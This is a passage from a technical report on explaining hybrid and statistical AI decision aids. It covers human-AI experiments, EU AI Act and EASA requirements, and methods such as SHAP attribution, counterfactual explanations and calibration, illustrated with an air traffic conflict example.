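With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have done slight harm or a fair amount of good. Even a 7-point recovery would not make up for the 11-point loss. Fok and Weld's theory predicts roughly this result, because image-based explanations usually mark the areas that influenced the model, and a marked area on an X-ray doesn't establish that the patient has pneumonia.

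With explanations, clinicians gained 4.4 points from the standard model and lost 9.1 from the biased one. On these estimates, the AI would help on average as long as the model was biased for fewer than about a third of patients. Without explanations, the limit would be about a fifth, though the intervals are too wide to show that the two limits differ. It would be more useful for a hospital to know which patients the model is biased for, and this information belongs in a statement of the operational design domain.

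Other clinical experiments find that explanations add similarly little. A systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a saliency map, which marks the parts of the scan that most affected the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

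A positive result can depend on which cases the researchers include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its mock-up algorithm always gave participants correct advice. In such a test, an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, will raise their accuracy. The test can't show how often they would have accepted wrong advice.

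*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an experiment in which physicians first chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw an explanation listing the factors behind it and how much each had contributed. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and contributions without telling the physicians. If the shuffled explanations influence physicians as much as the real ones do, the physicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Applicants could use a test like this to support the claim that their explanations are valid, as EASA's EXP-17 expects.

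### Averages across many experiments

Researchers have also pooled individual studies because they differ so much in task and participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

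Neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence had a significant effect on either measure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features, but that may go too far. If most explanations don't let people verify the answer, as Fok and Weld argue, we would expect an average effect near zero even if the few that do are useful. The results also varied widely between experiments, and there were too few studies to test whether explanations work better with particular kinds of AI.

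The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference clearly because it used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

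| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If they are right, experienced controllers who still resolve conflicts themselves are likely to judge this better than operators who supervise a system that outperforms them, or whose skills have faded because the system does most of the work.

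The 2024 analysis mostly covers older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, such as language models, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set, and found the same overall pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, so the second comparison is limited to those.

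This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without explanations (*p* = 0.002). The analysis is exploratory, because the two groups of experiments may differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. They report no similar advantage over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gain over unaided people would also rise if explanations simply persuaded people to follow a stronger AI, so the result is compatible with what Bansal and colleagues found.

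The method also calls for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

Dividing a task between people and AI looks more promising than explaining the AI's output. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave them different parts of a task did better on both measures. This evidence is also exploratory, and in the 2024 analysis only three experiments had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, with a positive but not statistically significant result. Hybrid systems are well suited to this approach because their designers know which constraints the symbolic part checks. The operator could leave those constraints to the system and concentrate on what they don't cover.

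### Ratings and acceptance are not decisions

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's assistance had helped them. On the beer reviews, 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence said yes, compared with 70% of those who also saw the expert explanations that adapted to its confidence. The figures were 49% and 65% for the book reviews, and 45% and 63% for the logic questions. These explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

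The same problem affects comparisons between types of explanation. The imaging review describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three explanation methods. Two of them, LIME and LRP, score the parts of an image by their influence on the AI's answer. The third creates a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that would have led the AI to a different answer. Counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and these ratings don't show that a clinician would diagnose more patients correctly. The review also describes a survey of 97 clinicians that reported high ratings for heat maps but didn't test any decisions.

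Fok and Weld's table allows a rough comparison of explanation types by performance. In 20 of its 29 tasks, the explanations scored or highlighted the inputs without showing whether the answer was correct, and none of these is listed as achieving complementary performance. Written rationales achieved it in four of seven tasks, all of them quizzes or question-answering. The type of explanation seems to matter less than whether its content shows if the answer is correct. None of these comparisons isolates rule-based explanations, the type that the symbolic part of a hybrid system would most naturally provide.

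Ratings can't show that an explanation is relevant in EASA's sense, but they still have some value because operators may switch off a system they dislike, as the facility managers in the building projects did.

The European project MAHALO built a machine learning system to detect and resolve air traffic conflicts. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* reports trials with 35 working controllers in two EU countries. The researchers varied the advice's conformance, or how closely it matched the controller's own way of working, and its transparency. For conformance, the system offered solutions modelled on the individual controller, on the group's average, or on an optimum. For transparency, controllers saw a basic display of the advice, a more detailed diagram, or the diagram with text.

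CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists acceptance, agreement, workload and subjective feedback among the measures. Conformance affected both how controllers resolved conflicts and how they responded to the advice. Acceptance is hard to interpret here, since controllers might accept personalised advice because it is good or because it is what they would have done anyway. In the second case, the system adds little and will repeat any bad habit the controller has. Measuring the quality of decisions would require an independent standard, such as the distance between the aircraft after the turn or the number of further conflicts it caused.

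MAHALO also can't show how controllers would respond to a hybrid system as this report uses the term. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic management research, calls the project's system "hybrid" because it combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. Both are machine learning methods, so the controllers were working with a purely statistical system.

### From the laboratory to the control room

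None of the 29 tasks in Fok and Weld's table took place in a control room. Participants in the maze and review experiments had one task at a time and little to lose. Operators in nuclear plants, process plants and power grids supervise equipment that keeps running while they read an explanation, and each action changes the conditions for the next. An explanation that helps someone with a maze could distract an operator from another alarm.

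Errors were also far more common in the experiments than anyone would accept in an approved safety system. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, about 20% of the mazes and 35% of the logic questions. People who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to keep checking. An operator might see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one, and may have stopped looking at the explanations by then. The much greater harm from an accident should encourage operators to check, as higher payment did in the maze experiment. The experiments can't show whether this would outweigh the effect of rare errors after a year of use.

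These experiments may also miss benefits that build up slowly. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld the AI's accuracy from participants and gave no feedback during the main task, to keep trust from affecting the results. In practice, operators learn the outcomes of many recommendations. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people form a better picture of an AI's abilities over time, which resembles what EASA calls latent explainability. A 20-minute session is too short to test this.

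The experiments with mazes, reviews and patients also didn't test missed alerts. The AI gave an answer in every case, so participants always had something to check, unlike a controller whose system misses a conflict. An experiment could measure how often controllers notice such conflicts with and without the system.

### Testing a hybrid system against a statistical one

None of the experiments above compares a hybrid system with a purely statistical one, so they can't show directly whether rules and traces lead to better decisions. The 2026 meta-analysis can't either, because it excluded rule-based decision aids. Research on hybrid systems has often focused on topics other than explanation. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) cites a review by Colelough and Regli of 167 publications from 2020 to 2024 on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines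 neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Only 28% of them addressed explainability, while 63% dealt with learning and inference. The share that tested explanations on people may be smaller still, because a paper can propose a method of explanation without testing it on anyone.

A fair trial could use the air traffic example in a simulator. One group of controllers would see a single network's advice, "turn right 20 degrees", and the network's confidence in it. The other group would see the rule, the two estimated distances and the solver's turn. Both systems would have to make the same number of errors, on the same encounters if possible. Otherwise the more accurate system would produce better results even if controllers ignored the explanations and just followed the advice.

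The trial should also include different kinds of error, because the trace won't help equally with all of them. Suppose the solver proposes a turn into airspace that closed an hour ago, because nobody updated its list of constraints. A controller who sees the list can notice that the closure is missing. But if the network predicts that two aircraft will pass 4.2 miles apart when they will actually pass 7 miles apart, nothing in the trace will look wrong. Fok and Weld's theory implies that the hybrid display would help with the first error, but would help with the second only if the controller could also check the estimate against the radar tracks.

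## What regulators require

Regulators are setting requirements without waiting for trials like this one, and the evidence they ask for depends on its purpose. To approve a system, an authority needs evidence that it will work in all the conditions its developers have stated. To supervise a system in use, the authority needs to see whether it still works as well as it did at approval, because traffic, sensors and software can change. After an accident, investigators need evidence about that one occasion.

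The documents also differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding law, although most of the duties described below don't apply yet. EASA's 2024 concept paper is guidance, and the agency's draft AI rules may still change.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safe operation of power and water supplies. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an independent body before sale.

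Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital whose clinicians read the output.

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, set these dates. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and some papers from 2026 still give the first of them. Lawmakers changed the dates in part because technical standards were late and EU countries were slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems.

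The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which decides whether many AI systems inside products count as high-risk. According to its recitals, the explanatory statements before the legal text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience doesn't have a safety function, and being part of a regulated product doesn't give it one.

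This could matter for a hybrid system with a runtime monitor. Suppose a lift has a learned controller that moves the cars to shorten waiting times, and a hand-written monitor that blocks movement while a door is open. The provider might argue that the controller only optimises performance and that the monitor, which is ordinary software, performs the safety function. If authorities agreed, the high-risk duties would not apply to the lift's AI, even though the controller issues the commands that the monitor has to block. The argument may well fail, because the recitals also connect the term to whether an AI system could harm people, and a controller that moves a lift clearly could.

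### Rules and knowledge bases under the Act

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Waller's slides give almost the same definition for EASA's work. A recital to the Act lists both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make this inference possible, so a knowledge-based system can be an AI system even if it has no learned part. The recital excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people.

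A hospital program that checks prescriptions against a hand-written list of drug interactions would probably fall under this exclusion. If the hospital applies the same list to a learned diagnostic model's suggestions, the whole system is an AI system, because one part of it infers. The provider then has to document both the list and the model. EASA's guidance instead leaves hand-coded software to existing software guidance.

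The position of physical models is less clear. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, exclude some systems that use machine learning to speed up an established physical simulation or to estimate one of its parameters. The Commission reasons that such learning does no more than basic data processing. A provider whose network corrects an equation-based prediction might claim the same exclusion, but the claim becomes weaker the more the correction changes the result.

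### Documentation for approval

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and keep it up to date. Authorities use it to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and so do *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that assess some systems before sale. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include:

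- The general logic of the system and its algorithms, with the main design choices, assumptions and trade-offs.
- The architecture, showing how the software components build on or feed into each other.
- The training data, including where they came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them.
- The tests, with their data and measures of accuracy and robustness, and with reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.
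- An assessment of the human oversight that the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its output.
- The system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and any changes planned in advance.

The architecture description is probably the most useful item for a hybrid system. In the air traffic example, it would show that the rule receives the network's two predicted distances without their standard deviations. An official who read separate accounts of the network and the rule might find nothing wrong with either and not notice that the rule doesn't account for the uncertainty in the predictions.

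Annex IV requires much more detail about training data than about written knowledge. It has no separate item for a knowledge base, so a provider would have to record each rule's origin, author and last revision date among the design choices, and could easily leave them out. Yet an outdated rule, such as one in a hospital's three-year-old list of drug interactions, can do as much harm as unrepresentative data.

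Most of this documentation is a global explanation. Describing a system's "general logic" doesn't require giving the reason for each result, so the provider of a purely statistical system can do it too, for example by stating what the network predicts, how the developers trained it and which inputs it uses.

### Information for deployers and operators

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the input data it needs and the circumstances that could create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

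The Act therefore doesn't require every high-risk system to explain each output, and people can often interpret an output without an explanation. Suppose a purely statistical model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%. If tests show that about 20 of every 100 patients with this score had a heart attack, a clinician knows what the number means, even though nobody can say why this patient received it. A hybrid system with a readable trace could also show the clinician how it reached the score, but the Act gives it no formal advantage.

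Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. Overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the concern behind the FDA's treatment of time-critical software. Under the checking model, this awareness matters less than interpretable outputs, which can reduce the effort of checking.

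Operators also need training to interpret a system's output. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026, and providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. For high-risk systems, Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

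### Supervision and incidents

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Both must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the events to record. A provider could therefore log a final recommendation without the prediction that led to it. A supervisor who found a rise in bad recommendations could not then tell whether the learned part or the rules caused it.

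National *market surveillance authorities* supervise systems after they go on sale. Article 74 gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and if they have either exhausted the tests and checks based on the documentation and data or found them insufficient.

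An authority reading the source code of a hybrid system would learn far more about the symbolic part than about the learned part. It can understand what the distance rule does just by reading the rule's code. The code that runs the network might be a few hundred lines of multiplication and addition, and would look much the same if the network predicted house prices, because only the weights would differ. Annex VII lets a notified body request the trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 doesn't mention them separately. An authority supervising the network after sale would probably learn more by testing it than by reading its code.

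Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it. Until it has informed them, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters particularly for the learned part, because if an engineer retrains a network after an accident without keeping a copy, there may be no way to find out how the original would have responded to the same input.

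### The affected person's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions, such as an applicant refused a loan, the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right covers decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This explanation comes after the decision and helps the person understand or challenge it. An operator needs an explanation beforehand, to decide whether to follow the output, and a regulator needs evidence about many more cases. The bank could satisfy the applicant by explaining that the system scored the application and that high existing debt was the main reason for refusal, but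 a regulator would still not know how often the system scores people wrongly.

### How the Act reaches aviation

Articles 11 to 14 don't bind the air traffic system directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the *Basic Regulation*, the EU law that sets the framework for aviation safety and for EASA. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists the Basic Regulation among the laws that the Omnibus amended, so this link is still developing.

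The Commission has to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). That section covers documentation, logs, transparency and human oversight, but not the conditions for access to source code or the affected person's right to an explanation. Taking account of the requirements also leaves the Commission more freedom than applying them would, so aviation rules could, for example, achieve the purpose of Article 12 through existing flight recorders.

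Existing aviation standards support the new requirements more fully for pilots than for air traffic controllers. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA pointed out that certification specifications for large aeroplanes already require a flight deck designed to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. Applicants can use these specifications as a starting point for AI that assists pilots. The EU regulation on air traffic management had no comparable requirement to consider human factors in equipment design. A change to the system needed a safety assessment that included its effects on people, but this is narrower than asking whether a controller can understand the display. Explanations for controllers may therefore need new rules.

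### EASA's objectives for engineers, authorities and investigators

EASA's concept paper has a separate set of objectives for people who need more technical explanations than operators do. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-08 are guidance for machine learning, and the air traffic example shows what they could mean in practice:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | In the air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
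| EXP-01 | Identify who needs explanations, apart from end users, with their roles and expertise | Engineers, certification officials and accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs explained | Officials need to know why errors increase near storms |
| EXP-03 | Document methods that meet these needs | Show how much wind and speed affect the predicted distance |
| EXP-04 | Let the system indicate confidence in its output | Report the uncertainty of the prediction |
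| EXP-05 | Let it monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain | Detect aircraft outside the region used in training |
| EXP-06 | Let it monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Compare predicted distances with actual ones |
| EXP-07 | Let it monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | Flag predictions with a large standard deviation |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data | Store each warning and its time |

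The first three mainly support approval. The next four provide information for both supervision and operators. EXP-08 covers keeping that information for later use, and EXP-09 covers recording whatever else an investigator needs. EASA expects these technical explanations to be necessary at every level of AI, whereas explanations for operators become necessary at Level 1B. The amount of technical explanation needed depends mainly on how critical the system is to safety.

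Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help engineers strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. Explaining a few outputs can't establish the last of these, because a developer might explain a thousand predictions correctly and still miss a rare combination of wind and altitude that produces a dangerous error. EASA also treats *learning assurance*, a disciplined process for managing the data, training and testing, as a prerequisite, but accepts that this process may not make the inside of a complex model such as a neural network transparent enough.

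The methods that EASA suggests for EXP-03 mostly come from image recognition. Some explain the model as a whole, for example by generating the input that most strongly activates part of the network. Others explain a single output, for example with a saliency map. Such maps did little for clinicians' accuracy in the experiments, but engineers use them to find problems in training. For example, if a map highlights a hospital's label on an X-ray instead of the patient's lungs, something went wrong in training.

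EXP-04 can be hard to meet in hybrid systems because it calls for confidence in the output of the "AI/ML constituent", which can include conventional software after the learned model. If the constituent includes the distance rule, its output is the conflict alert. The network's standard deviations don't directly give the probability that the alert is right, so the designer has to carry the uncertainty through the rule, which gives the 71% chance calculated earlier. This calculation is easy for one rule with two inputs but much harder when a reasoning engine combines dozens of uncertain facts, especially if their errors are related.

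Under EXP-05, the system should monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose 5% of the training flights were in very strong winds. One such flight is within range and is no cause for concern. But if 60 of the next 200 flights are in such winds, instead of the usual 10 or so, the distribution has changed, even though every input is within range. A monitor can check the range on each flight, but it needs many flights to detect a change in distribution.

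EXP-06 is hard to achieve with an air traffic system because the controller acts on its predictions. If the controller turns an aircraft after an alert, the two aircraft no longer pass at the distance they would have reached without the turn, so nobody can check the 4.2-mile prediction. The developer can measure accuracy on encounters that the controller left alone, but the system predicted no conflict in most of these, so good accuracy on them is little evidence that the alerts are accurate. The developer can partly solve this by comparing the predicted positions with the actual ones up to the moment of the turn.

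EASA has two further objectives for *surrogate models*, which imitate a slower and more detailed reference model, often one based on physics. The applicant should establish how accurate the reference model is (SU-01) and identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate adds (SU-02). For example, if a physical model's predicted distances can be wrong by up to 0.3 miles, and a network trained on that model can differ from it by up to 0.2 miles, the network's predictions could be wrong by up to 0.5 miles. Comparing the network with the physical model would show an error of at most 0.2 miles, so the applicant also has to show that the physical model is accurate enough.

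### Aviation rules still in preparation

The objectives above will not become law in their current form. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are meant for the areas named in Article 108 of the Act, and later for other parts of aviation.

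The proposal applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. It covers supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reproduces the agency's notice, which leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based methods, hybrid systems and generative AI for a future extension. The draft would therefore cover the network in the air traffic example but not a hybrid system as such.

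Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, but as of 10 September EASA had not yet issued its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan lists regulations on air traffic management, controller licensing, ground equipment and aerodromes, among many others, so the exact duties of an air traffic system's developer will depend largely on this second proposal.

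Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, drafted in June 2026, is part of the guidance, not the draft rules. It adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, and also covers Level 3, at which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. EASA announced it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The announcement mentions symbolic AI but not hybrid systems, and guidance on each part of a hybrid system wouldn't necessarily cover how the parts connect.

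Applicants with a hybrid system therefore have to use several sources of guidance to make their case. The 2024 objectives cover the learned part, established software guidance covers hand-coded rules, and the guidance on reasoning engines is still a draft. Even for the learned part, EASA mostly sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting them.

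Guidance can affect an approval before new rules take effect. EASA may refer to the concept paper in a particular certification project's documents. Authorities can also write a *special condition*, an extra requirement for a feature that existing specifications don't cover adequately. The UK Civil Aviation Authority consulted on one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, which draws on EASA's framework. It mentions the common criticism that machine learning is an unverifiable black box, "unlike rule-based software". That contrast holds better for a short list of rules than for a large knowledge base.

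Some developers already promise explanations. Kairós Aeroespacial says its FOR-DEC AI, which helps flight crews compare options and identify uncertainty, is intended to make its reasoning traceable to the crew. EASA chose it from 50 entries as one of ten finalists for a competition at its September 2026 conference. According to Ryan, attendees voted for the winners. EASA's selection was not an approval, and an authority would still have to examine whether the trace accurately reflected the system's reasoning.

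### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have approached AI by starting from rules written for conventional equipment and licensed staff. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of gaps in its regulatory guides, which are not binding but describe acceptable ways to meet its rules. Some gaps arose because a guide was written on the assumption that a person would perform an action, and others because software and testing guidance was written without AI in mind.

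Binding law also supported the assumption about people. NRC rules at the time let only licensed operators, and trainees in limited cases, handle a reactor's controls. A system that recommended an action to an operator fitted these rules much more easily than one that moved the controls itself.

The NRC also published a joint paper with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators in September 2024. It gave developers considerations rather than requirements, and discussed how the design around an AI component can limit the consequences of its failure. A runtime monitor is meant to do this in a hybrid system, though an independent conventional safety system could do the same for a purely statistical one.

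### Requirements compared

The following table covers the documents that set or propose requirements specifically for AI.

| Regulator and document | Legal status | What needs explaining | Evidence | Are hybrid systems named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU authorities: AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | The whole system, and its outputs as far as users need to interpret them | Technical documentation, signed test reports, logs and instructions | No, but a recital names machine learning and knowledge-based methods |
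| EASA: concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | The learned model and its individual outputs | Documented explanation methods, confidence levels and monitoring results | Yes, in its overview of AI, but its objectives cover only machine learning |
| EASA: NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Evidence on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Yes, as a later extension |
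| EASA: concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in addition to the earlier scope | Not yet final | Not in the announcement, which names symbolic AI |
| UK CAA: special condition | Put out for consultation | Systems based on machine learning | Draws on EASA's framework, including learning assurance and explainability | Its title covers only machine learning |

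## What the learned part and the symbolic part can each explain

EASA's objective EXP-03 lets applicants choose how to explain a model, but their options depend on which part of the system produced the result. A rule engine or solver can record its steps as it runs. A neural network does not record reasons for its outputs, so engineers have to infer them from its inputs and outputs, or describe how reliable the network is.

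### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a number for its share in a prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known tool for this. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. It treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between a given prediction and the model's average prediction.

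The calculation needs a value *v*(*S*) for every set *S* of features. In SHAP, this is the model's average output over all cases that have the same values as the present case for the features in *S*. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

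Suppose the air traffic network used only two features, the wind and the difference in speed between the aircraft. Its average prediction over all encounters is 6.0 miles. The average is 5.6 miles over encounters with the present wind, 5.0 over those with the present speed difference, and 4.2 over those with both. Adding the wind first changes the prediction by −0.4 miles (from 6.0 to 5.6), and adding it second changes the prediction by −0.8 (from 5.0 to 4.2). The wind's share is the average of these, −0.6. The share of the speed difference is −1.2, the average of −1.0 and −1.4. The two shares add up to −1.8 miles, the full change from 6.0 to 4.2.

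Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But this result assumes a particular choice of *v*, and a different choice gives different shares.

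SHAP's choice can produce odd results. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, where both features are 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so only feature 1 matters. The average output is 0.75 overall, 1 when feature 1 is 1, and 1.25 when feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 therefore changes the average by +0.25 if it is added first and by −0.25 if it is added second, which gives it a share of 0. Feature 2 changes the average by +0.5 and 0, which gives it a share of 0.25. SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2, even though it makes no difference here, because feature 2's score depends on rows where feature 1 is 0.

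*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already proved that such cases exist. These cases show that the scores can be misleading, but not how often they are in working models. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), for example, the researchers chose a model's outputs so that the features that mattered would score zero. Létoffé and colleagues propose fixing the method by basing *v* on whether a set of features guarantees the output. If a set that does so is worth 1 and any other set is worth 0, feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

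Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical tools approximate the values, often by treating the features as independent. An aircraft's speed and altitude are not independent, so the tool may run the network on a very slow airliner at cruising altitude. The training data contained no such flight, so the network's output means little, but it still affects the scores. The survey lists this sensitivity to correlated features among the method's known weaknesses.

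To test whether attributions are faithful, engineers can remove the features with the highest scores first and see how fast the prediction changes. If removing low-scoring features changes it just as fast, the scores are wrong. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses this deletion test and its reverse, insertion, and notes that faithfulness varies significantly with the choice of *v*. Engineers must also choose what replaces each removed value. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend measuring stability as well. If two almost identical encounters get very different attributions, a controller should not rely on either attribution.

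### What would have changed the prediction

A *counterfactual* is a changed input that leads to a different output. For example, the controller might learn that if the second aircraft were 15 knots slower, the predicted distance would be 5.1 miles and the alert would disappear. Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations of a learned model to check, because an engineer can run the network on the changed input.

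The rerun confirms only how the network behaves, so slowing the aircraft may not help if the network misjudges the effect of speed. A smaller change, such as a slightly different heading, may also remove the alert, but the display has to leave out most of the possible changes.

Létoffé and colleagues describe explanations that cover every possible input. An *abductive* explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee the output. A *contrastive* explanation is a set of features that could change the output if only their values changed. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing this property. In the table above, feature 1 alone is both kinds of explanation. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could change the output without changing any of the features that guarantee it.

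These explanations are proofs about the model, so they are stronger than SHAP scores. But computing them for a large network requires a solver that can reason about all its inputs, and the tools that verify collision-avoidance networks already scale poorly. Engineers can instead derive the explanations from a sample of the model's behaviour, but the guarantee then covers only the sample.

### How sure the network is

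A controller who knows which inputs mattered still needs to know how likely the prediction is to be right, so the network can also output its confidence. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.8 miles means that about 68% of the actual distances will be within 0.8 miles of the predicted ones. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the predictions are right. Engineers test this by grouping past predictions with the same stated confidence and counting how many were right.

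Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for some cases. Suppose the system has given 1,000 alerts with a stated probability of 71%, and 710 were correct. Of these alerts, 900 were for cruising aircraft, and 675 of them (75%) were correct. The other 100 were for climbing aircraft, and only 35 were correct. A controller who relies on the stated 71% for a climbing aircraft would be about twice as confident as the record justifies.

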